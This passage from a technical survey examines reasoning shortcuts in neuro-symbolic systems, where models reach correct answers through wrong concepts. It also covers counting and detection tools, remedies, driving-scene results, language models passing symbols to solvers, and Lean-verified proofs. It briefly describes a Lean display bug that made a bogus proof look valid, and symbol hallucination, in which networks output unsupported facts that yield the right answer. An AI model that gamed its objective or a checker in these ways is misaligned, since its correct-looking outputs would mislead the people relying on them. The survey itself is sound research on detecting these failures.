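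Suppose the training data covers every combination and the extractor can learn any map. If n combinations lead to the same answer, the extractor can read each of them as any of the n, so there are nⁿ ways to read that group. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, multiply these numbers over all answers to get the total number of groundings that fit the data. In the driving example, one combination leads to "go" and three lead to "stop", so the total is 1¹ × 3³ = 27, of which 26 are shortcuts.

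Exclusive-or is the rule in the lamp example, where the answer is 1 if two binary digits differ and 0 if they are the same. The combinations 00 and 11 lead to 0, and 01 and 10 lead to 1. Of the 4⁴ = 256 possible maps, 2² × 2² = 16 fit the data, which leaves 15 shortcuts. One of these is

00 → 00, 11 → 00, 01 → 01, 10 → 01

In this shortcut, the first learned digit is always 0 and the second is the answer. The neural network computes the exclusive-or itself, and the inference layer then applies the correct rule to that result and a zero, which leaves the result unchanged.

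An extractor that reads each digit separately cannot do this, because it never sees both digits at once. It has only four ways to read a digit: correctly, reversed, always as 0 or always as 1. The last two make the answer 0 every time, so they don't fit. Reversing both digits does fit, as it did in the lamp detector, and is the only shortcut left.

For three binary digits whose exclusive-or is the answer, an unrestricted extractor has 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 groundings that fit. When Marconato, Teso and Passerini trained a small network on this task without further safeguards, it learned one of the shortcuts. For the sum of two decimal digits, about 5 × 10⁷⁸ groundings fit if the extractor processes both images together. If it processes each image separately and the data contains every pair, only the correct grounding fits.

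Road scenes are harder to divide up than pairs of digits. If the pedestrian variable could depend only on pedestrians and the red-light variable only on red lights, the driving example would have no shortcuts. But the image has no separate part for each variable, so a network that detects pedestrians can also use the pixels that show the traffic light.

Switching from one common neuro-symbolic design to another doesn't reduce the number of deterministic shortcuts, because they all give the answer that the logic requires when the extractor is certain about the concepts. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) argued that reasoning shortcuts arise wherever the rules let a system derive the right label from wrong concepts. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts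 is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

### When a count of zero guarantees correct concepts

A concept extractor is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the training data and the rules. The count of extractors that fit includes only deterministic ones, but an extractor can also spread probability over several concept values. For exclusive-or, it might assign a probability of one half to 00 and one half to 11. The answer is then certain to be 0, even though each digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. There are infinitely many such mixtures, so ruling out the deterministic shortcuts might seem to leave many others.

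Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-Based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, prove that it doesn't. If the count of deterministic shortcuts is zero, every system that fits the data perfectly has the correct concepts. For a system with fixed rules, the theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The labels depend on the image only through the concepts, and the system has the same rules that produced the labels.
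- Every image shows its concepts unambiguously. A pedestrian hidden behind a van would violate this.
- Each combination of concepts has exactly one correct answer.
- Hedging doesn't pay. If the extractor divides its probability between two combinations with different answers, the system becomes less certain of its answer than it could have been by committing to one of them.
- The system fits the whole distribution that the training data comes from, and not just a finite sample of it.

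The assumption about hedging, which Bortolotti and colleagues call extremality, extends the result from deterministic maps to mixtures. Suppose an extractor splits its probability equally between 0 + 1 and 0 + 2. The inference layer then gives the sums 1 and 2 a probability of one half each, so the loss is higher than for a confident correct reading. An extractor can hedge without raising the loss only between combinations that have the same answer. But then it could also always choose a wrong one, which would be a deterministic shortcut. If there are no deterministic shortcuts, there are therefore no mixed ones either. The assumption holds for DeepProbLog and several other common designs.

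Bortolotti and colleagues' experiments are consistent with the theorem. They trained DeepProbLog with the correct rules and measured its answers and concepts by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false detections. On the sum of two digits, which has no shortcuts, it scored 0.98 for answers and 0.99 for concepts. When they changed the task to whether the sum is odd or even, it scored 0.99 for answers but 0.43 for concepts. On a task with pictures of simple objects, it scored 0.99 for answers and 0.25 for concepts.

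The extractor read each digit separately in these experiments, so that precaution was not enough for the odd-or-even task. The system can read every odd digit as 1 and every even digit as 0, and the sum of the two readings will be odd exactly when the true sum is. The extractor did merge many digits. A positive count shows only that shortcuts exist, and the training biases discussed earlier affect whether the system learns one. Here a shortcut needs two categories while the correct grounding needs ten, which probably makes the shortcut easier to learn.

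An ambiguous task can still determine what some of the concepts mean. *A learnability analysis on neuro-symbolic learning* (He and Li, 2025) shows that a system can learn the concepts if and only if exactly one grounding fits the rules and labels. When several groundings fit, the concept error that remains with unlimited data depends on how much they disagree. If they all agree about pedestrians and differ only about some other concept, the training answers still determine what the pedestrian variable means.

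### Perfect answers and unlimited concept error

The count doesn't measure how wrong the concepts can be. Yang and colleagues address this by comparing the answer loss, which training reduces, with the concept loss, which we would measure if we knew the true concepts. The concept loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the extractor assigns to the correct combination.

Yang and colleagues also define the complexity of a set of rules as the number of concept combinations that a label rules out, averaged over the data. If there are C possible combinations, the maximum is C − 1, because a label never rules out the true one. In the driving example, C is 4. "Go" rules out three combinations and "stop" rules out one, so if half the images have each label, the complexity is 2.

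Their theorem is that whenever the complexity is below C − 1 and the extractor can learn any map, an extractor can have zero answer loss and an arbitrarily large concept loss. For example, suppose the extractor moves almost all its probability to "red light only" on images of a pedestrian alone. The answer is still "stop" with certainty. The concept loss on those images is 4.6 if the true combination keeps a probability of 0.01 and 13.8 if it keeps one in a million, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

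The concept loss can be unbounded because it punishes confident mistakes without limit, but the share of misread images can't exceed 100%. In the driving example the share must be lower, since only a clear road leads to "go" and the extractor has to read those images correctly. The theorem shows only that such an extractor exists, but this is enough to rule out any general argument that a low answer loss implies a low concept loss, however good the training results are.

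### Reading each part separately

Such an argument does work for some tasks if the extractor has to process each part of the input separately. *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision* (Wang, Tsamoura and Roth, 2023) studies inputs made of M parts, such as M images of digits. It assumes that the parts are drawn independently from the same source and that the same classifier processes each one.

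M-unambiguity concerns inputs in which all the parts have the same value. The rules are M-unambiguous if two such inputs with different values always have different answers. Adding two digits meets this condition because 0 + 0, 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and so on all give different sums. Exclusive-or doesn't, because 00 and 11 both give 0.

When the condition holds, the concept error is at most of the order of the answer error to the power 1/M, as the answer error approaches zero. An example shows where the power comes from. If 1% of all images are threes that the classifier reads as fives, then both images will be of this kind in 0.01% of pairs. For each of these pairs, the system computes 5 + 5 = 10 when the true sum is 6. So if the answer error is no more than 0.01%, no single kind of misreading can affect more than 1% of the images. With two parts (M = 2), the limit on each kind of misreading is the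 square root of the answer error.

This argument does not hold for exclusive-or, because the answer stays the same when the classifier labels two zeros as two ones. Wang and colleagues show that when the condition fails, a classifier can get every concept wrong and still get every answer right.

For sums, the limit is much tighter than a square root. Misreading exactly one of the two digits always changes the sum, so once the concept error is small, it can be at most about half the answer error. Products are M-unambiguous, because different digits have different squares, but they are less favourable than sums because a misread digit doesn't change the product when the other digit is zero.

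If M-unambiguity holds, enough data guarantees a classifier with low concept error, provided that the candidate classifiers are not too varied and include one that gets every answer right. The number of examples needed can grow steeply with M, though for sums it rises less sharply as the desired accuracy increases.

The two-sum training set doesn't satisfy Wang and colleagues' assumptions, because it never pairs a digit with itself. Independent draws would eventually produce 4 + 4 and 5 + 5, the pairs that prevent errors from cancelling. The result is also compatible with Yang and colleagues' theorem, which allows the extractor to look at the whole input. For the sum of two digits, that freedom raises the number of groundings from one to 5 × 10⁷⁸.

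### When the system learns the rules as well

For many tasks nobody can write down the rules, so concept-based models learn both an extractor that turns the input into concepts and an inference layer simple enough for people to inspect from data. Bortolotti and colleagues call it a joint reasoning shortcut when such a model fits the training data but learns unintended concepts, unintended rules or both.

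The definition of an intended solution has to be looser here, because the learned concepts have no names until someone compares them with labelled examples. Bortolotti and colleagues allow the model to list the concepts in a different order or represent their values differently, as long as the inference layer undoes the change. The lamp detector with both switches reversed would pass under this definition, because its two variables still encode the positions of the two switches and an engineer can correct the labels afterwards. A model that merges several digits into one value would fail, since no relabelling can separate them.

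In one example, a model has to tell whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training pairs are even–even, odd–odd and odd–even, but never even–odd. The model can learn to read an even digit as 0 and an odd digit as 1, and to subtract the second reading from the first. This gives 0 for the first two kinds of pair and 1 for the third, so every training answer is right. But for an even digit followed by an odd one, it gives −1 instead of 1.

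The counting formula extends to pairs of a map α and a set of rules. It counts the pairs that together fit the training data, then subtracts those that are correct in the looser sense. There are far more joint shortcuts than ordinary ones. In a version of the odd-or-even task with only a few small digits, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 ordinary shortcuts and about 100,000 joint ones. They prove, under similar assumptions, that if the joint count is zero, a perfect fit guarantees the intended concepts and rules, up to reordering and relabelling.

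The digit sum meets this stricter condition too. On that task, a concept-bottleneck model that learned its rules without concept labels scored 0.98 for answers and 0.99 for concepts, about the same as DeepProbLog with the rules supplied. On the odd-or-even task, the concept-bottleneck model scored 0.90 for answers and 0.09 for concepts. Its learned rules scored 0.54 when given the true digits, roughly what guessing would achieve.

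They then trained the same kind of model on the three kinds of pair from the subtraction example. It scored 0.99 on new pairs of those kinds and 0.01 on pairs with an even digit followed by an odd one. Random guessing would have scored higher on the second group, so the model was following a definite wrong rule. Labelling every digit during training raised that score only to 0.40, because knowing the digits doesn't determine what to do with them. The score reached 0.97 when they also trained the inference layer directly on true digits and their correct answers.

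## Finding and removing reasoning shortcuts

A developer can look for reasoning shortcuts before training, by working out which groundings fit the rules and the data, or after training, by examining the concepts the model has learned. Analysis before training covers every model that meets its assumptions. Examining a trained model shows what that model learned, but usually requires concept labels, which neuro-symbolic training is meant to make unnecessary.

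### Checking a task before training

The formula for counting shortcuts is hard to apply directly because the number of possible groundings grows quickly. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduced a tool called countrss that uses existing logic software to do the counting. It represents a grounding as a table of zeros and ones, with a 1 wherever a true concept value maps to a learned one. It then writes a logical formula about the table's entries that is true when every training example still gets the right answer, so each solution is a grounding that fits the training data. For small tasks the software counts the solutions exactly, and for larger ones it estimates the number to within a chosen factor, with a chosen probability.

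One example uses three binary digits as concepts. When the training data contains every combination of digits, countrss finds 6 groundings if the task is to say whether all three are 1, and 24 if the task is to compute their exclusive-or. With a single training example, the exclusive-or task has 192 groundings, and the all-ones task has 48 if the example's answer is yes or 336 if it is no.

A short calculation reproduces all five numbers. Suppose each learned digit depends on a different true digit and reads it in one of four ways: correctly, reversed, always as 0, or always as 1. This gives 3! × 4³ = 384 candidates. Exclusive-or allows any order of the digits and any even number of reversals, which leaves 6 × 4 = 24. The all-ones task allows only changes of order, which leaves 6. Both totals include the intended grounding, so exclusive-or has 23 shortcuts and the all-ones task has 5.

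The count of 24 groundings depends on countrss's assumption that the extractor cannot combine the digits freely. Without this restriction, the same exclusive-or task has 65,536 groundings. Marconato and colleagues note that the formula would then be far too large for current software. The tool also assumes that every image shows its concepts unambiguously and that each combination of concepts has one correct answer. Its user has to know which combinations occur in the training data. It works on every task in the benchmark suite except BDD-OIA, a set of real dashcam images.

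A developer who only wants to know whether a task has any shortcuts can use the procedure by Takemura and colleagues, which treats the rules as constraints on a mapping from inputs to concepts. It checks that the intended mapping satisfies the constraints, excludes that mapping, and has a logic solver search for another. If the solver proves that no other exists, the task has no shortcuts of the kind it searched for. On eight benchmark tasks, searches that stopped after 10,000 mappings took about half a second or less.

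Their theory considers only one-to-one mappings, in which the system uses each concept exactly once. In the MNIST-Half task, the digits run from 0 to 4 and the training sums are 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. The intended mapping is the only one-to-one mapping that fits these sums. But if two digits can share a reading, the system can also read 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2. Ordinary training does nothing to prevent this, and trained networks often merge concepts. When the solver searched without the one-to-one restriction, it found shortcuts in all eight tasks.

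The result also depends on how the task is encoded for the solver. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, points out that a one-to-one mapping needs as many concept values as network outputs, whereas the driving tasks have 20 independent detectors with two values each. In another benchmark, CLE4EVR, the objects' colours, shapes, materials and sizes come from lists of different lengths. Takemura and colleagues report 5,759 one-to-one shortcuts for it without giving the encoding that made such a mapping possible. Xu does not dispute the count, but shows that the encoding can change the results. When Xu forced all the attributes into one shared list of values, symmetries failed to relate 91% of the pairs of solutions, compared with 0% when each attribute kept its own list.

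Xu also tested whether this kind of analysis predicts where trained models go wrong. Ten rounds of training on digit arithmetic produced 94 cases in which a model misread digits but still got the answer right. All of them occurred when the product was zero, because then one digit has to be 0 but the other can be anything. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 behaved like zero, all the errors occurred with 7 instead.

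### Examining a trained model

If some test images have concept labels, the developer can compare those labels with the concepts the model predicts. Bortolotti and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on sums in which the digits were either both even or both odd. Its F1 score was 0.94 for the sums and 0.06 for the digits.

They also define a measure called concept collapse:

collapse = 1 − p/m

Here m is the number of concept values that occur in the test data and p is the number that the model ever predicts. A model that uses only four of the ten digits has a collapse of 0.6, and DeepProbLog's was 0.61 on this task. The measure misses any shortcut that keeps the concepts separate, such as reading every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. On a task with patterns of coloured shapes, Logic Tensor Networks, a design based on fuzzy logic, had a collapse of 0.00 although its concept score was only 0.35.

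Changing the rules can expose a shortcut without checking the model's concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues did this with computer-generated traffic scenes, where they could work out the right action under any rule. When they added an exception for emergencies, DeepProbLog's score for choosing actions fell from 0.80 to 0.62.

A developer with no concept labels can train several models and compare the concepts they predict. If a task has no shortcuts, all models that fit it perfectly must agree, so disagreement between accurate models is evidence of a shortcut. The developer can measure this disagreement by averaging the models' concept probabilities and calculating the entropy of the average, which is higher when the probability is spread more evenly over different interpretations of the input. If one model is certain that an image shows a pedestrian and another is certain that it shows a red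 light, the average gives each interpretation a probability of one half, and the entropy is one bit.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence, because models trained in the same way share the same biases and may all learn the same easy shortcut. If training instead picked at random among the 60 groundings in the two-sum digit problem, two models would rarely agree.

### Changing the rules and adding tasks

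Shortcuts depend on the rules, the training data, the training objective and the extractor's architecture, and a remedy can change any of these. The most direct way to change the rules is to add a constraint, such as a rule in a driving system that a traffic light is never red and green at once. An extractor that mistakes pedestrians for red lights would then break the rule whenever a pedestrian appears next to a green light. This only helps if the training data contains such scenes, and some rules can't be tightened this way; for example, addition can't be edited to distinguish 4 + 5 from 3 + 6.

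A developer can instead train the same extractor on several tasks at once. A grounding then has to give the right answer on all of them, as if the developer had joined their rules with "and". In the two-sum problem, where the training sums are 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, suppose the system also has to say whether the first digit is larger, or to give the product:

| Answers in the training data | Readings of 4 and 5 | Readings of 3 and 2 | Groundings that fit |
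|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| Sum and "is the first larger?" | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Sum and product | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A check of all 10,000 ways to read the four digits shows that the sum and product together leave more than the intended grounding, contrary to what Marconato and colleagues write. Addition and multiplication ignore order, so the system can still read 4 as 5 and 5 as 4, and it can independently swap 3 and 2. The comparison question rules out both swaps because its answer depends on the order. When added to the sum alone, it removes fewer groundings than the product does, but it removes exactly the unintended ones that the product leaves.

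Training on both sums and products can work well on other data. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* used a training set with three pairs of digits. DeepProbLog's concept score was 0.00 when it trained on sums alone, 0.38 on products alone and 0.998 on both. Logic Tensor Networks and a third design, which uses the rules as a training penalty, also scored above 0.98 when trained on both.

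This remedy requires a set of correct answers for every extra task. Developers also often can't tell which extra task would help, though they can compare candidates by counting the groundings each one leaves.

### Labelling concepts

Labels for the concepts themselves rule out groundings directly. In the two-sum problem, two labels are enough, one for a digit in each sum. One label isn't enough, because it has only ten possible values and there are 60 groundings to tell apart. Takemura and colleagues prove that, in general, with r concept values and k shortcuts, identifying the intended grounding takes at least log(k + 1)/log r labels, rounded up. Some cases require a label for every concept on which the groundings disagree.

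Their repair algorithm finds a shortcut, fixes one of the concepts that the shortcut gets wrong, and repeats until no shortcuts remain. It needed only one or two fixes for the digit tasks, but for BDD-OIA it had to fix all 21 concepts, so the traffic rules did not reduce the labeling the developer had to do. The algorithm also reportedly failed on the computer-generated driving scenes after 100 rounds. That is hard to reconcile with their description, since each round fixes a new concept and there are only 21 concepts.

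These results concern extractors that interpret each kind of input in only one way. An extractor that takes a whole scene as input can be correct on every labelled combination of concepts and still misread the unlabelled ones. In the worst case, a developer would have to label an example of every combination, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of concepts.

Prototypes are a way to get more from a few labels. In the method of Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, the network turns each image into a list of numbers, which is a point in space. The prototype of a concept is the average of the points for its labelled examples. The probability of a concept then depends on how close its prototype is to the new image:

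P(concept c | image) = exp(−d_c) / Σ exp(−d)

where d_c is the squared distance to the prototype of c and the sum covers all competing concepts. If the image has a squared distance of 1 from the prototype of a 3 and 3 from that of a 5, and all other prototypes are far away, it is a 3 with a probability of about 0.88.

The distances also affect training, because when the rules allow several readings, the update for an unlabelled image depends mostly on the prototypes near it. In Andolfi and Giunchiglia's example, a picture of a dog produces a training signal with a strength of about 2.0 for "dog", 0.3 for "cat", 0.25 for "duck" and 0.0005 for "shark". In an ordinary network with the same loss, the strength is about 1.0 for all four. A reading that satisfies the rules therefore has little influence if the image looks nothing like the labelled examples of that reading.

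With one labelled example per concept, the method raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 0.04 to 0.96 on the sums of even or odd digits, and from 0.25 to 0.94 on the coloured shapes. If every concept has a labelled example, the number of shortcuts falls as far as it would with full concept labels. This guarantee assumes that images of each concept form a separate cluster. Handwritten digits cluster fairly readily, but a concept such as "obstacle" covers things that look very different. Concepts without a labelled example can still end up in the wrong cluster.

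### Penalising lost information

Some remedies change the training objective and need no extra labels. One adds a second network that reconstructs the image from the learned concepts and some information about style, such as the slant of the handwriting. If the extractor maps both 3 and 5 to 4, the second network lacks the information to reconstruct the right digit. Reconstruction therefore discourages groundings that merge concepts, provided the style information doesn't reveal the digit.

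In the two-sum problem, 24 of the 60 groundings merge at least two digits, and the other 36 keep all four distinct. Reconstruction can rule out the 24 but none of the 36, since a network can learn to draw a 3 for the symbol "1" as easily as for the symbol "3". The surviving shortcuts are easier to repair, because a developer with a few labelled digits can rename the symbols.

The reconstruction network makes training slower and more complicated. It also suits street scenes poorly, because it would first have to separate a pedestrian from everything else in the picture. Contrastive learning is a simpler and faster way to keep concepts apart. It trains the extractor to give the same concepts for slightly altered copies of an image and different ones for different images, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will avoid shortcuts.

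Training can also reward the model for using all concept values about equally often. This counteracts collapse but doesn't determine which value belongs to which concept. Smoothing keeps the model from giving any reading full probability, but it doesn't solve the problem either, because it still allows mixtures of readings that lead to the same answer.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* compares these remedies on a version of the even-or-odd task with 16 of the 100 possible pairs. DeepProbLog's concept score was 0.001 without a remedy. Reconstruction, the reward for using all values, and the concept labels supplied in the experiment each left it unchanged when used alone. Combining the labels with the reward raised it to 0.88, and using all three raised it to 0.96. The design that uses rules as a penalty scored at most 0.62 with any combination. A remedy that fails alone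 can therefore still help in combination, and one that works for one design may not work for another.

### Reading objects separately

Changing the architecture can make some shortcuts impossible to learn. For example, having the extractor read each digit separately leaves far fewer groundings that fit.

One experiment examined 30 accurate models of each design, trained on every possible pair of digits. When the extractor processed both digits together, 97% of the DeepProbLog models learned a shortcut, as did 83% and 100% of the models of the other two designs. When it processed them separately, none did. For the exclusive-or of three binary digits, the rates were 100% when the digits were processed together and 0% when they were processed separately.

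The exclusive-or result probably depends on having three digits. If one network reads all three and reverses each one, the answer changes, so training penalises the reversal. With two digits, as in the lamp detector, the answer stays the same, so training doesn't penalise the shortcut. Reading the digits separately also doesn't make up for combinations missing from the data, and all the models in the even-or-odd experiment already did this.

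When the objects don't come as separate images, someone has to find them first. For driving scenes, this means drawing boxes around them by hand or using a detection program, which makes its own mistakes.

Designers can also change how the logic connects to the network. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) encodes the rules and constraints together in one matrix, and reports that such choices strongly affect shortcuts.

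### Results on real driving scenes

BDD-OIA has about 16,000 training images, with labels for 21 concepts and four possible actions. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* gives these F1 scores for DeepProbLog:

| Training | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels only | 0.714 | 0.394 |
| With a reward for using all concept values | 0.721 | 0.481 |
| With concept labels | 0.682 | 0.605 |
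| With both | 0.683 | 0.617 |
| Extractor trained on concept labels only | 0.648 | 0.603 |

Concept labels made the concept predictions much better and the action predictions slightly worse. A score of about 0.6 is still low, but shortcuts don't explain all of the remaining error. The extractor in the last row never trained on actions, so it could not have learned a shortcut from them, and it did no better. Some of the labels are also poor. In many images where the car may turn left, annotators marked the concepts that permit the turn as absent.

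In their survey, Marconato and colleagues tabulate whether each of ten remedies prevents all shortcuts on various tasks. For BDD-OIA, they list four as failing, including concept labels and prototypes, and the other six as untested. Andolfi and Giunchiglia report that prototypes significantly improved the concepts learned on this data, but some shortcuts could still remain.

### Uncertainty about ambiguous concepts

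When a developer can't remove a shortcut, the next best thing is a model that is uncertain about the concepts the shortcut affects. If the training data can't distinguish a pedestrian from a red light, the model should give each reading a probability of one half, while staying confident about green lights. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference (2026)* describes the ideal as giving equal probability to every reading consistent with the data.

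Most neuro-symbolic systems can't represent this uncertainty, because they predict each concept independently. Take a scene with a pedestrian and no red light. The model should give a probability of one half to "pedestrian only" and one half to "red light only", which makes each concept present with a probability of one half. But if the system treats the concepts as independent, it gives a probability of one quarter to each of the four combinations, including neither being present. A clear road means "go", so the probability of the correct answer, "stop", drops from 1 to 0.75. Training penalises this drop and pushes the model towards confidence in one reading, even though the data doesn't favour it over the other.

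Marconato and colleagues describe two methods that avoid the problem. One, called bears, trains an ensemble of extractors, usually five to ten, with a loss term that pushes them towards different concepts. One extractor may learn to read the scene as "pedestrian only" and another as "red light only". Each extractor predicts the concepts independently of each other, but the ensemble's average gives each of these readings a probability of one half and a clear road a probability of zero, so the car still stops with certainty. When the task determines a concept, the extractors have to agree on it, so the average stays confident.

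NeSyDM needs only one model. It starts with every concept hidden and reveals them in steps, so that later predictions can depend on earlier ones. Once it has predicted "no pedestrian", for example, it can predict a red light with certainty. In experiments, its uncertainty was at least as well calibrated as that of bears, and its concept accuracy on out-of-distribution data was at least as high.

Neither method removes a shortcut, but both can show a developer which concepts to label. According to Marconato and colleagues, asking for labels where bears is uncertain works better than asking where an ordinary model is uncertain, since ordinary models are often confident about concepts they get wrong. But the usefulness of this uncertainty depends on how differently the ensemble's members interpret the concepts. If they all learn the same shortcut, their average will be confident and wrong.

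### Proofs about learned concepts

Formal verification can prove that a network has some property for every input in a specified range. For a driving system, the property might be that the car always stops when there is a pedestrian on the road. No formula defines a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so neuro-symbolic verification uses a trained concept extractor for that part of the property. The verifier translates both networks into logic and tries to prove:

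for every image x, if the extractor detects a pedestrian in x, the system stops

The proof doesn't cover any image in which the extractor misses a pedestrian. Such errors are especially hard to notice if the property uses the same extractor as the driving system. Suppose the engineers want to prove that the car never drives on in an emergency when there is a pedestrian, but the extractor swaps pedestrians and red lights. The rules make the car stop whenever the "pedestrian" variable is on, so the proof succeeds. The car will still drive on in an emergency when someone is in the road. An independent extractor that recognises pedestrians correctly would let the verifier find a counterexample. But to know that it recognises them correctly, the engineers would need the same kind of evidence about grounding that they lacked for the original system.

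## Language models that hand their reasoning to a solver or proof checker

The hybrid systems described so far learned their concepts from final answers, which is why an extractor could swap pedestrians and red lights without penalty. In a newer kind of hybrid, a language model already trained on huge amounts of text, and often images, translates the problem into symbols, and an exact tool reasons over them. The tool may be an ordinary program, a solver that searches for values satisfying a list of constraints, or a proof checker. Because this hybrid doesn't need training on final answers, the model isn't rewarded for a wrong translation that happens to give the right answer, but it can still translate wrongly.

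### One problem, step by step

One example is this story: "Anna took her son Ben to the zoo. His sister Carla stayed at home." The question is how Carla is related to Anna.

| Step | Result | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| The language model extracts the facts | Ben is Anna's son; Carla is Ben's sister | No. It could reverse a relation or leave one out |
| A programmer supplies the rules | A son's sister is a daughter | No. Carla could be Ben's half-sister through his father |
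| The program applies the rules to the facts | Carla is Anna's daughter | Yes, given those facts and rules |

If the language model also writes the rules, as it does when it writes a whole program, the second step depends on the model too. The model can even bypass the program by listing its own conclusion, such as "Carla is Anna's daughter", among the facts, so that the program only repeats it. The same thing happened in the exclusive-or shortcut, where the neural network computed the answer and the logic added nothing.

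Exact inference is still useful. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on family stories of this kind. When a program did the reasoning, the model's accuracy stayed high as the questions needed more steps. Its accuracy was lower when it reasoned in text alone.

### Symbol hallucination

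Stein and colleagues mainly asked whether neuro-symbolic training is still worthwhile. They compared two trained systems, Scallop and ISED, with language models that received only a prompt and passed their symbols to a program. The table shows the best trained system's lead over the best prompted one. The last column gives the share of problems in which Scallop's network had produced the true symbols, counting only problems that Scallop got right and the prompted Gemini model got wrong.

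| Benchmark | Task | Trained system's lead in accuracy | Scallop's symbols true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum5 | Add five handwritten digits | +0.11 | not measured |
| HWF5 | Evaluate a handwritten formula | +0.25 | not measured |
| CLUTRR | Work out a family relation | −0.39 | 0.00 |
| Leaf | Name a plant from a photograph | +0.31 | 0.16 |
| CLEVR | Answer questions about a picture of objects | −0.15 | 0.14 |

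So when Scallop beat the language model, it usually used wrong symbols. Stein and colleagues call this symbol hallucination, where the network outputs symbols that don't appear to be in the input but lead the program to the correct answer. The term covers reasoning shortcuts and cases where the program is faulty, so that only wrong symbols give the right answer. In one family story, the language model extracted the correct facts, but the program could not deduce an answer from them. Scallop's network produced the unsupported fact that Benjamin is Timothy's son, and the program then answered correctly.

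The program for the leaves is a decision tree that uses a leaf's edge, shape and texture. To check these symbols, Stein and colleagues asked people to look at photographs that the language model had got wrong and Scallop had got right. Judged against their answers, Scallop's error rate was 58.8% for the edge, 60.0% for the shape and 46.7% for the texture. The texture figure is unreliable because agreement between people was barely above chance (0.05 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The photographs probably don't show texture clearly enough to judge.

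The comparison in the last column leaves out every problem that both systems solved and favours problems with unclear pictures or a faulty program, so the low scores there don't mean that Scallop's symbols were nearly always wrong. It also doesn't show how often the language model reached a right answer from wrong symbols. A separate test suggests that the trained networks had adapted to quirks of their data. Adding 3% random noise to the images lowered accuracy on handwritten formulas by 0.21 for the trained system and 0.06 for the prompted one. On leaves, the drops were 0.11 and 0.06.

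The language models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025. The larger ones came closer to the trained systems' performance or outperformed them. Newer models would probably read the symbols even better.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. Its kernel, a small core program, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier results.

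In August 2026, dozens of copies of Anthropic's model Claude, working as a team of agents, produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and no other mathematics. Over eleven days, the agents wrote and proved the 29,511 theorems in the finished proof, in about 13 million lines of Lean.

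The agents' platform had checked each theorem separately, so the team rebuilt the whole proof as a single project. That build fails if the proof has a gap or uses any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones. A tool called comparator confirmed that the theorem matched a reference statement and replayed the proof through the kernel. A second, independently written kernel also accepted the proof. Such checks are necessary because the software around the kernel can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used a bug, since fixed, to make Lean display a nonsensical proof as correct, although a list of the proof's axioms revealed the problem.

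We can trust a proof that the kernel has checked without examining the internals of the model that wrote it. The agents did make mistakes. One approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. If nobody had noticed, the agents would have wasted time on the lemma, but the kernel would not have accepted a proof of it.

People had to check that the Lean statement of Fermat's Last Theorem was the right one. If someone had left out the word "positive", the statement would have been false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and Lean would have accepted a one-line refutation. If they had limited n to multiples of 4, the statement would have followed from a case that Fermat proved. Lean would have accepted that proof too, although it would not have covered n = 3 or n = 5.

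### Statements that differ from what people meant

*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) calls a translation into Lean faithful if it correctly represents the objects, assumptions and relationships of the original. Faithfulness does not depend on whether the statement is true or whether anyone can prove it.

In November 2025, an AI system called Aristotle wrote a Lean proof of Erdős Problem 124, which the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), an online discussion among Lean users, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that someone who knew the problem first had to confirm the statement. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, replied that the proof was correct but that Erdős had asked two versions of the question. Aristotle had solved the easier version, which appears in two 1997 problem collections,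 and its proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder version in the original paper.

Changing one word in a mathematical problem can change its answer. Erdős Problem 741 concerns the density of sets of whole numbers, which is roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to the set. For some sets, this share never settles as one counts higher, so mathematicians also define an upper and a lower density. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that an AI agent disproved one part of the problem for exact density and proved it for upper density. The version for lower density is still open.

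Errors like these are common enough that mathematicians use AI provers to find them. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 Lean statements maintained by Google DeepMind. Contributors have fixed 291 that did not express the intended problem. The maintainers regularly run provers on the collection, and most of the resulting proofs and disproofs reveal faulty statements, so an unexpected proof or disproof is a reason to reread the statement. Sometimes the original text is at fault. Repeated attempts to formalise Erdős Problem 978 showed that the published question omitted several conditions, including that one of its numbers must not be a power of two.

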